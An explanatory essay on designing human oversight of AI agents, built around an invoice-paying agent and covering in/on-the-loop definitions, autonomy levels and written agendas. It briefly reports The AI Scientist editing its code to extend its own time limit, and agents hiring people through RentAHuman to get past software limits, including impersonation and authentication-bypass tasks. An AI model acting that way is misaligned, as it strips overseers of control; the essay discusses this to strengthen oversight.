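# Where to place people in the operation of AI agents

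## What an AI agent does, and what it means to be in or on the loop

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. A chatbot can draft a letter, but the user has to send it. An agent can look up the address, write the letter, send it and deal with the reply, and the user may not see any of these steps.

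Human oversight means having people notice and correct an AI system's mistakes. It developed mostly for systems that produce one output at a time, such as a credit score or a suggested diagnosis, which a person could review before anyone acted on it. An agent instead takes many small actions, many of which take effect immediately, so anyone who wants people involved has to decide where in the work to put them. The usual terms for this choice are "in the loop" and "on the loop". Both are older than today's agents, and people in different fields use them to mean different things.

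### One run of an invoice agent

A company might use an agent to handle its supplier invoices. On Monday morning, an accounts clerk gives the agent the goal of processing last week's invoices and paying the ones that are in order. Under its standing limits, the agent may pay only suppliers on the company's list, and it needs the finance manager's approval for any payment above €5,000. To meet this goal, the agent plans to collect the invoices from the mailbox, find the purchase order for each one, compare quantities and prices, ask the supplier about any differences, and pay the invoices that match.

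The agent then makes tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to open a PDF, look up an order or submit a payment. Each call returns a result, and the agent uses that result to choose its next step, so nobody can write out the full sequence in advance. Suppose an invoice is for 120 boxes of printer paper but the order was for 100. The agent might search for an amended order, write to the supplier, or find that the warehouse logged 120 boxes and conclude that the invoice is right. At the end, the agent delivers a result (payments made, queries still open, a short summary) and leaves a trace, which is the record of its steps, tool calls, results and commentary. A run is the whole process from receiving the goal to delivering the result or stopping.

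A person could act on this run at many points, called positions. Before it starts, the manager could change the limits or read the plan. During the run, the software could hold a payment until someone approves it, or the agent could ask the clerk about the 20 extra boxes. The clerk could also watch the agent work and stop it, or pause it and sort out the paper order by hand. Afterwards, someone could check the payments against the orders or read the trace.

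Some positions need software that makes the agent wait for a person. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes one design, in which the agent sends a structured request when it meets a condition that calls for a person. The request contains the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and the constraints that apply. A separate component decides who in the organisation should answer and through which channel, such as a messaging app for urgent requests and email for less urgent ones. It then returns the answer to the agent, which resumes the task.

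### Where the vocabulary comes from

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing and acting. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In the 1970s engineers began to let computers run such loops while a person stayed in charge of the computer, an arrangement called supervisory control. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied operators who remotely controlled the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles, with a computer doing part of the work.

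Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, took the term "supervisory control" from an analogy with managing staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes the loop itself, with only "blanket authorization and adjustment from the supervisor". Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors.

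They also described a cycle of five functions that recurs in every form of supervisory control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) maps this cycle onto an agent's run, which it divides into specification, action and inspection.

| Function | What the supervisor does | With the invoice agent | Phase of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the computer should do and when it should stop | Chooses which suppliers and amounts the agent may handle | Specification |
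| Teach (or instruct) | Puts the plan into the computer | Writes the goal and limits into the agent's instructions | Specification |
| Monitor | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments | Follows the agent's steps on a screen | Action |
| Intervene | Breaks into automatic control to stop a task or take it over | Halts a payment or settles an invoice by hand | Action |
| Learn | Draws lessons for better planning | Reads the trace and tightens a limit that let an error through | Inspection |

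The functions operate on different timescales. In Sheridan and Hennessy's scheme, the supervisor makes adjustments within the monitoring step at very short intervals, returns from intervening to instructing at longer ones, and applies lessons from learning to planning only at still longer ones. Someone supervising the invoice agent might likewise stop a payment within seconds but change the supplier list once a quarter.

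The best-known definitions of these phrases come from weapons policy. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three groups. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. At the time, the US Air Force expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

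A person on the loop may have little control over the machine. The same report gives the example of the C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to the writer Peter W. Singer, its operator has about half a second to override it, and few operators are willing to challenge it. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if that person's supervision was too limited to matter.

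The choice also depends on speed in civilian engineering. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and a human on the loop where people may be too slow to approve everything. It recommends a human out of the loop where regular contact with an operator is impossible.

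Machine learning researchers have used these words more loosely. To them, "human in the loop" often means an annotator who labels the training examples that a model is least sure about, a technique called active learning. That person shapes the model but may never see it make a decision in use. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, complain that many systems with the label are really the reverse, with the human controlling the system and the AI supporting the human. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) used the phrase for a broad set of architectures in which humans and autonomous agents interact to complete a task. That probably describes how people use it fairly well, but a company that promises "a human in the loop" in this sense tells its customers very little.

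### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a more exact definition, based on cause and effect rather than the spatial picture. A human is in the loop if a decision process, such as one that ends in paying an invoice, cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override that output or the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

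The difference is clearest on the levels-of-automation scale, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's report. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reprints the ten-level version. At level 1 the human does everything. From level 2 to level 4 the computer offers options and narrows them down to one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. At level 7 it acts and then tells the human, at level 8 it tells the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the human.

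Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, although the step looks like another small increase in the machine's authority on the scale. At level 5 the machine acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. Suppose a €7,000 invoice comes up while the finance manager is at the dentist. The manager has the same screen and the same two buttons at either level. At level 5 the invoice waits, and the supplier may be paid late. At level 6, with a one-hour veto window, the money leaves the account when the hour is up.

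A person who watches and chooses not to act may be in the loop or on it. If the output needs their sign-off to take effect, they act as a gate, however routine the sign-off has become. Otherwise, their inaction makes no causal difference to that output, though Baum and Laux add that watching still has value because the person would have stopped a bad output.

Gates vary too. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, model the human as an oracle, which in computability theory is an outside source that a computing machine can question. They distinguish three set-ups:

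- Under trivial monitoring the machine computes its answer for every input without the human, which corresponds to a total function.
- With a single human action at the endpoint, the machine prepares one question and the answer to it is the output. This is a many-one reduction. A manager who accepts or rejects the finished payment list works this way.
- In an involved interaction the machine can ask repeatedly, and each answer can change what it does next. This is a Turing reduction. The agent asks the clerk about the extra boxes, goes off to find a delivery note, and comes back with another question.

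Chiodo and colleagues call all three "in the loop". By Baum and Laux's test the trivial monitor is not in it at all.

The causal definitions also have a gap when applied to a whole run. Under the company's rules, the manager must approve large invoices but not small ones. The manager is not a gate for the run, because the agent can pay small invoices without approval. The manager is not a switch either, because a switch requires every default path to lead to an output, and large invoices stay unpaid unless the manager approves them. Baum and Laux define each role relative to a particular process, so their approach allows the process to be divided into smaller decisions. The manager is then a gate for payments above €5,000 and, given the means to stop them, a switch for the rest. This matters for agents because one run contains many kinds of action, so a single label for the run will usually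 be wrong.

A person can be in or on the loop without doing any good. A manager who clicks "approve" on everything is a gate but provides no real oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone on the loop who is prepared and positioned to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that capacity, not just a person's presence in the chain.

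### Three ways of being on the loop

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop position by when the person's influence takes hold.

In the synchronous mode, someone monitors the system as it works and can step in before an output takes effect. The standard case is the clerk who watches the invoice agent and can press a stop button. The clerk can also step in some time after the agent acts. If the agent queues its payments during the day and the bank sends them at five o'clock, a clerk who checks the queue at four can still remove a bad one. Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency". Their own example is a batch of decisions that the system releases only after review. This does not quite fit their definitions, because if nothing goes out until the reviewer has finished, the reviewer looks like a gate. The category better fits a batch that goes out at a fixed hour unless somebody objects.

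In the asynchronous mode, people periodically review what the agent has already done, through daily logs or weekly audits. A clerk who finds a wrong payment in Friday's review may be able to ask for the money back, but the review can affect only the agent's later runs, for instance through a changed setting.

Anticipatory oversight is a form of being on the loop in which a person sets in advance the constraints and authorisations under which the agent will act, and nobody needs to watch when it does. Designers also constrain how a system will later behave, but Baum and Laux give three conditions that together distinguish oversight from design: the person shapes a process that is already in service, does so for a specific setting, and can inspect how the system behaves and revise the constraints in response. A finance manager who sets a payment ceiling at €5,000, reads the agent's traces and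 lowers the ceiling to €3,000 is exercising anticipatory oversight, whereas a developer who hard-codes a ceiling that nobody can later change has made a design choice.

Only synchronous intervention can change the decision at hand. The other two modes, auditing and setting limits, act on the process that produces decisions. An auditor judges whether a given payment was acceptable, while someone setting limits judges whether the range of payments the agent may make is narrow enough.

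Some writers call a person in this last position a "human over the loop". The term comes from a taxonomy by Singh and Szajnfarber, who compared decades of work on humans and machines by how each arrangement divides tasks and relates the human to the AI. Baum and colleagues cite a description of the category as giving people power over the system's goals and constraints, and they equate it with the anticipatory mode. The two match only roughly, because someone who sets the goals and constraints once and has no further involvement could also have that power, and Baum and Laux would call that design.

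### One person, several positions

Baum and Laux illustrate the positions with a self-driving car, whose driver can hold three of them on one journey. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is a gate for that decision. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so for routing the driver is a switch. It brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver has no real-time role in braking. But if the driver can adjust how sensitive the braking is, perhaps within a range fixed by law, that is anticipatory oversight.

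The finance manager could similarly hold several positions: approving large payments, being able to halt the agent while it writes to suppliers, reading a sample of traces on Friday and revising the supplier list at the end of the month. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on the kind of action. Holding several positions has a drawback, since a person who takes part in a process may lose some of the critical distance needed to oversee it.

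### Why agents strain the usual designs

People conventionally oversee an automated process by approving its outputs one by one or by reviewing the overall figures from time to time. Baum and colleagues argue that neither method works for agents. In their example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. If she reviews every action, she reduces the agent's work to a series of single decisions and loses the reason for using it. She could preserve its autonomy by reviewing only the overall pattern, but she would then miss much of what she cares about, such as who may hear about unpublished work.

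Invented but plausible numbers illustrate the first problem. Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a week with 15 tool calls each. Approving all 3,000 actions at 20 seconds each would take a person nearly 17 hours. A clerk who needs five minutes per invoice could do the whole job by hand in the same time. Approving only the 200 payments takes far less time if the approver glances at each one, but an approver who compares each invoice with its order is again doing most of the clerk's work. Watching without approving is also hard, as Cummings notes that people find it very difficult to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Approvers also lose attention as they approve many harmless requests, which is called approval fatigue.

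Reviewing totals fails in a different way, by missing small losses that repeat. Suppose the agent accepts price differences of up to 2 per cent, because rounding and exchange rates routinely produce them, and one supplier starts adding 1.5 per cent to every bill. If the company does €8,000 of business a week with that supplier, the weekly overcharge is €120. No single payment looks wrong, and €120 is too small to notice in a weekly total of €160,000, yet over a year the company loses more than €6,000. By the time the total looks odd, the company has already lost the money. Baum and colleagues call failures like this trajectory-level, meaning that they show only when many actions are viewed together.

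Sheridan and Hennessy described part of this difficulty in 1984, when they observed that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex, semi-autonomous system. But Baum and colleagues point out that the supervisory-control tradition developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth. A plant operator can compare a pressure reading with its set point, but someone supervising an AI agent has no equivalent measurement to show whether a supplier's explanation for 20 extra boxes is true.

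Their argument is based on how agents work, without experimental evidence, and it applies most strongly to the two extremes of approving everything and reading only totals. Many arrangements lie between these. Cheng and Cheng, who agree that human intervention cannot be continuous, would bring a person in when an action has a large financial impact, when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, or when a case lies outside what the system normally sees. Baum and colleagues similarly present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention during the run, with conditions set in advance for when the agent must hand a matter to a person. Someone still has to write those conditions before the run starts, and an agent set to refer overcharges above 2 per cent will not refer one of 1.5 per cent.

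## Deciding which functions need a person

Before anyone can write the conditions under which an agent must turn to a person, they have to know which parts of the work need one. Four questions about each of the agent's functions give most of the answer:

1. Does a person hold information the agent lacks, such as a preference or local knowledge?
2. Does the act need a person's authority, identity or physical presence?
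3. Can someone undo the act, and at what cost?
4. Would a person catch errors that an automated check misses, in the time available?

### Working through the questions

A person is necessary when they know something relevant that the agent cannot look up. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust the estimate. For the invoice agent, the missing fact might be a phone call in which the office manager agreed to take 20 extra boxes of paper. If staff logged such calls where the agent could read them, nobody would need to supply the information each time.

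Authority depends on rules more than on ability. An agent with the finance manager's bank password can submit a €50,000 payment as easily as the manager can, even if the company has not authorised it to. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the general point that a weak model can hold broad credentials and a model that reasons well may have no authority to act.

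When a person should step in depends mainly on how hard the agent's action is to undo. If a mistake is easy to fix, someone can check the work, or a sample of it, afterwards, but they have to check a payment before it goes out if the money would be hard to recover.

Human reviewers can miss many of a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that an audit found 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 per cent were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers contributed.

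Some actions are hard to undo and hard for anyone to check in time. Requiring a person's approval for these does little good. With a payment, for example, a company would do better to delay it by a day, cap its size, or not let the agent make payments.

For the invoice agent, the answers might look like this:

| Function | Information only a person has | Authority, identity or presence | Undoing a mistake | Would a person catch more? | Where a person belongs |
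|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect invoices | None | None | Cheap; the supplier sends a reminder | No | Nowhere |
| Find the purchase order | Sometimes, if staff ordered by phone | None | Cheap before payment | Rarely | Clerk answers when no order turns up |
| Compare quantities and prices | None | None | Cheap before payment | No, for a single invoice | Manager sets the tolerance |
| Write to a supplier | Sometimes, the history of the relationship | Only for a concession | A second email usually repairs it | Sometimes, on tone | Clerk reads a sample and approves concessions |
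| Accept or reject a difference | Often | Yes, to accept goods nobody ordered | Cheap before payment, awkward after | Yes, after asking colleagues | Clerk decides |
| Confirm a disputed delivery | Yes, if the log is wrong | Presence in the warehouse | Cheap before payment | Yes, by counting | Warehouse worker counts |
| Act on new bank details | Yes, a trusted phone number | Yes | Very hard if the request is a fraud | Yes, by phoning the supplier | Clerk phones, manager approves |
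| Pay up to €5,000 | Rarely | Manager grants it in advance | Slow and uncertain | Not at a glance | Manager sets the limit, clerk can stop a payment |
| Pay above €5,000 | Sometimes, such as an open dispute | Manager's approval | Slow and uncertain, with more at stake | Yes, with time to read | Manager approves each one |
| Write the summary | None | None | Cheap | Yes, by comparing it with the bank statement | Clerk checks a sample |

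The two kinds of payment are treated differently because of the amount of work involved. If ten of the week's 200 invoices exceed €5,000 and the manager spends ten minutes on each, the approvals take 100 minutes. Reading the other 190 with any care would bring back most of the work the agent was meant to save.

Sorting functions one at a time can still miss a failure that arises only across a series of actions. Ten payments of €4,900 to one supplier in a week would each pass, though together they come to €49,000. Decisions about which functions need a person also go out of date. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues described even advanced AI systems as failing after minor variations in a task, which is a poor description of today's agents. A better model can change what a person adds by supplying information or catching errors, but the manager's authority stays the same until the company changes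 its rules.

### Why "who is better at it" is the wrong test

An older way to divide the work is to list what people and machines each do better, then assign tasks accordingly. Engineers call this MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues object that this method treats the person and the machine as separate components and ignores how each affects the other's work.

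In 2017, a collision involving the destroyer USS John S. McCain killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain chose to run it in manual mode. The captain did not know that this also changed the helmsmen's task, because manual mode removed safeguards and let them transfer steering between stations without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed.

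A much milder version of this could happen in the accounts office. A clerk who matches every invoice learns which suppliers round up and which send duplicates. Once the agent does the matching, the clerk sees only the odd cases and has less background for judging them. The answers in the table depend on the clerk still having this knowledge, so the company should revisit them after the agent has been running for a while.

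### When the agent hires the person

A function that needs someone physically present may not need an employee. RentAHuman is an online marketplace where software can hire people. According to Zhu and Cai, its documentation describes an interface that lets an agent search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect evidence that they did the work, and release payment.

They also cite a February 2026 preprint that examined 303 tasks on the site and attributed 99 of them to API keys, which let a program use a service, or the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Both channels are meant for software. Tasks on the site included impersonation, reconnaissance and getting around authentication checks. The preprint covers only one site at one moment. A program submits the tasks that arrive through an API key, but a person may have told it what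 to ask for.

The invoice agent could use such a service to pay a courier €15 to photograph the paper boxes in the warehouse. If the agent cannot settle the query without the photograph, the courier is a gate for that decision. But the courier has no authority over the payment and no reason to ask whether it is correct. Zhu and Cai also worry that an agent could buy physical presence or access tied to someone's identity, and so get past the technical limits on its software. Hiring people should therefore be a separate function in the table, with its own spending limit and a list of forbidden tasks.

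### What the person is there to do

Deciding that a function needs a person leaves open what that person should achieve. Crootof and colleagues, who write about regulation, found that policymakers rarely specify this when they require a human in the loop. The researchers list nine roles, and one person can hold several.

| Role | Purpose | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a rule to the case or counter bias | Clerk notices a bill for goods that never came |
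| Resilience | Act as a backstop or stop the system in an emergency | Someone halts all payments when the agent starts paying twice |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Clerk explains to a supplier why the company withheld payment |
| Dignitary | Treat the people affected as people | Manager speaks to a sole trader before ending the contract |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Manager answers to the auditors |
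| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | A signature on a form that nobody reads |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Large payments wait overnight |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | The company keeps the clerk's post |
| Interface | Connect users with the system | Clerk takes suppliers' calls and enters the details |

What a person needs depends on their role. Someone there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone there to justify a decision must understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone there only to absorb the blame just has to be present, which is why Crootof and colleagues adopt the term "liability sponge".

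A position that works well for one role can be useless for another. Someone who reads the agent's traces on Friday can explain to a supplier why Tuesday's payment was short, but can't stop that payment. A clerk with a stop button can halt a run of duplicate payments, but the button doesn't help the clerk explain them to the supplier. A manager who has five minutes to sign off 190 payments adds some friction and gives the auditors a name, but corrects almost nothing, though the company might mistake the signature for error-checking.

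Sometimes a person's stated role hides another one. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals who want to keep their jobs often argue that they are needed to correct errors. Keeping them can serve both aims, but if accuracy is the real concern, a better algorithm might serve it as well as a person would. Crootof and colleagues also cite an experiment by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Involving a person might therefore make a decision more acceptable even when the person's explanation is wrong.

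How much each role matters depends on the setting. Processing most invoices doesn't affect anyone's dignity, so the company can concentrate on correction, resilience and accountability. A company using an agent to screen job applicants would need to weigh these roles differently.

### Five roles for the user

Crootof and colleagues sort people by purpose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort them by how they work with the agent, and get five levels of autonomy:

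- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. The clerk processes the invoices and has the agent look up an order.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. The clerk handles foreign suppliers while the agent does the rest.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly. The agent asks the clerk how to treat the extra boxes.
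- **Approver (level 4).** The agent involves the user only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password or a signature for a consequential action.
- **Observer (level 5).** The agent makes every decision. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose any of these levels, however capable the agent is. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. To illustrate this, they describe how one agent would work at each level with the same model, tools and request (a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy).

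The example shows how consulting differs from approving. Before writing the report, the level 3 agent might ask what the user most wants from it. The level 4 agent picks a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. The agent should ask an open question when the person has information it lacks, because a yes-or-no prompt draws out little of what they know. Approval suits cases where the agent needs the person's authority.

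The claim that autonomy is a design choice is only partly right. Developers can make a strong agent stop and ask, but a weak agent won't be able to do a hard job unsupervised just because its developers no longer make it ask. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. A company could therefore move its agent from level 3 to level 5 just by swapping in a better model.

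A single level has the same problem as a single "in the loop" label, since people's roles change with the kind of action. With the invoice agent, the clerk is a consultant on discrepancies, the manager is an approver for large payments, and both are observers while the agent matches invoices to orders. Feng and colleagues partly allow for this, since their level 4 user can specify in advance which actions need approval. But they also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A supplier or a bank could not tell from a level 4 certificate whether the approvals covered payments or only logins.

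Zhu and Cai reject the single ladder for a related reason: it hides what matters most for risk. They would separately describe an agent's authority, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. An agent that reads invoices unsupervised and one that pays them unsupervised could both be at level 5, but only the second can lose the company's money.

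The levels are also a poor guide to how hard each role is. Feng and colleagues describe the approver as more passive than the consultant and suggest that level 4 can spare users excessive cognitive load. Level 4 does involve fewer interruptions, but an approver has to reconstruct how a payment came about from what the agent presents, whereas an operator already knows. An approver who skips that effort is rubber-stamping, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem at this level.

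Some users do not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what the agent could do and what they were supposed to do themselves. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

### What overseeing an agent involves in practice

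The best account so far of this work comes from software development. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used coding agents several times a week. They found four kinds of oversight work:

- **A priori control** means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
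- **Co-planning** means drafting the plan with the agent and splitting the job into small pieces. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code to show the agent what to do.
- **Real-time monitoring** means following the agent's actions and stopping it when it goes wrong.
- **Post hoc review** means checking the finished code, testing it and sending it back for repairs.

The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the categories partly reflect the questions. The differences in effort between these stages are more informative. Developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely monitored agents live, which the researchers suspect was because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers who caught a problem during a run found it hard to get the agent back on track, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt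 and start again.

The developers reviewed the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer, working on code that had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes built only for a demonstration. Asking whether mistakes can be undone would lead to roughly the same choices.

Reviewing was harder because the developers had not written the code. One spent quite a bit of time working out how to change a font size. The developers also had to review everything again after each round of repairs, since the agent might have altered something else.

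To cope, developers used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, though Zhu and Cai warn that agents with the same training data or sources can make the same error.

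Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, which seems fair when the tests are good. But the shortcuts affect whether a review catches errors. A reviewer who reads only the test results will miss whatever the tests miss, and a clerk who looks only for the agent's green "matched" label adds nothing to the matching software's check. The company should count a review as a separate check only if the reviewer looks at something the software did not.

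The study did not measure how many errors the developers caught. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The tasks were also small, so people who supervise longer runs may work differently.

More recent figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, reports that the share of agent sessions spent on meta-work, including managing other agents, writing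 standing instructions and checking output, rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months. Because these figures measure agent sessions, they do not show how much of people's own time the work takes.

A long wait for human input may do a business no harm, so it is a weak reason to remove a person from a function. Anthropic's report presents human attention as the bottleneck, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reported for Fortune that waiting for human input caused 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions. But Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the report does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and Neely notes that the measure counts someone going home for the night as a bottleneck. If the invoice agent asks for an approval at six in the evening and the manager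 gives it at nine the next morning, the agent waits 15 hours. Unless the invoice was due that night, the company loses only the ten minutes the manager spends on the approval.

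## Before the run: setting limits and reviewing the plan

A person can shape a run before it starts by setting the conditions under which the agent will act, or by reading the agent's plan and changing it. The conditions apply to every run until someone revises them, while a plan covers a single run. Both methods take far less attention than approving each action, but it is less clear how much they determine what the agent later does.

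### The written agenda

Anticipatory oversight needs something for the person to set and revise. Baum and colleagues call it the normative agenda, a written statement of the terms on which a person (the principal) delegates work to an agent. It has four kinds of content:

- purposes, meaning what the agent should pursue and which purpose comes first when two conflict
- authorisation boundaries, meaning which actions, data and counterparties are off limits
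- considerations, meaning the values and commitments the agent should weigh when no rule settles a case
- escalation triggers, meaning the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a person

A manager who delegates to an employee leaves most of this unwritten. New staff pick it up from colleagues, and the manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on either with an AI agent, so the principal has to write down what matters. Current agents can read a company's old correspondence and answer questions about it quite well, but a good answer does not guarantee that they will act accordingly.

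The main example is the research leader's secretary agent, which handles her correspondence and meetings. Over a week it turns down several students who want supervision. Each refusal makes sense by itself, because the slot was taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on them, and she considers mentoring students a central part of her job. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asks for it, and then to several more. Each has some reason to see it, but the confidential work circulates far more widely than she would allow.

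The agent responds well to proximal reasons and badly to distal ones, terms Baum and colleagues take from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's work on self-driving cars. A proximal reason is close in time to one action and narrow in scope, such as the fact that three o'clock is taken. A distal reason is a broader plan, value or duty, such as the commitment to mentoring. A car can brake and merge perfectly in response to proximal reasons and still fail to serve its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

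In this literature, a system "tracks" a reason if its behaviour would change if the reason changed. If the research leader stopped supervising students and the agent still declined exactly the same meetings, it would never have been tracking her commitment to mentoring. The agenda is meant to put distal reasons into a form the agent can track.

She cannot list all her reasons in advance, and Baum and colleagues do not ask her to. She writes down what she can, lets the agent work, inspects what it did and revises the agenda, then repeats the cycle, which they call a spiral. When she inspects the agent's work, she may find a commitment she held but never wrote down, or a case in which the agent had to choose between two considerations she had not ranked. Other people, such as the students, can also object at this point.

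They also want the agenda to include reasons as well as rules, because rules have exceptions that nobody foresees. The secretary agent may decline unsolicited requests from the media, but the research leader would want it to make an exception for a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. If the agenda explains why she declines such requests, the agent is more likely to spot the exception.

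### A sample agenda for the invoice agent

With the finance manager as principal, the invoice agent's agenda might fit on one page:

> **Purposes**
> - Pay valid supplier invoices by their due date.
> - Resolve any doubt about an invoice before paying it, even if the payment will be late.
>
> **Boundaries**
> - Pay only suppliers on the approved list, and only to the bank details on file.
> - Without approval, pay no more than €5,000 at a time and €10,000 a week to any one supplier.
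> - Accept a price difference of up to 2 per cent on an invoice.
> - Do not edit supplier records, hire anyone or accept goods that nobody ordered.
>
> **Considerations**
> - Small suppliers may depend on prompt payment, so do not leave their queries until last.
> - Most discrepancies are honest mistakes, so write to suppliers with that in mind.
> - Keep each supplier's prices confidential, including from other suppliers.
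>
> **Hand over to the clerk**
> - Any invoice with no order, request to change bank details, or dispute about what arrived.
> - Any supplier whose accepted price differences add up to more than €200 in a month.
> - Anything this page does not cover.
>
> **Hand over to the manager**
> - Any payment above the limits.
>
> **Review**
> - The clerk reads a sample of traces every Friday. The manager revises this page every month.

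The €200 trigger alerts the clerk in the second week to the supplier who overcharges by €120 a week. The weekly cap catches the ten payments of €4,900 at the third, which would take the total above €10,000. The manager would probably not think of either rule at the outset, and would add them after a review finds a case.

Baum and colleagues consider only a single person as principal. They leave organisations to later work, mainly because responsibility is harder to assign when several people share the oversight. A company that adopts such an agenda therefore has to decide separately who may change which line of it.

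### Configuration and guidance

Some lines of the sample agenda are limits that software can enforce, while others depend on the agent's judgement. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, draws a similar distinction. It calls the work a person does before a run "steering" and divides it into configuration and guidance.

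Configuration determines which folders and outside services the agent can reach, how much computing time or how many tool calls it may use, and which actions need approval. Guidance directs the agent's work within those limits. A user might explain the background, revise the plan with the agent, break a big job into small steps or supply part of the solution. For the invoice agent, the €5,000 cap is configuration. Telling the agent that the paper supplier always ships in boxes of 20 is guidance, and so is giving it last month's correctly matched invoices as examples.

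A limit works as configuration only if the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe a case from the testing of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. The testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A cap that appears only in the agent's instructions is guidance, so the invoice agent's payment cap belongs in the payment software or at the bank, where the agent has no permission to edit it.

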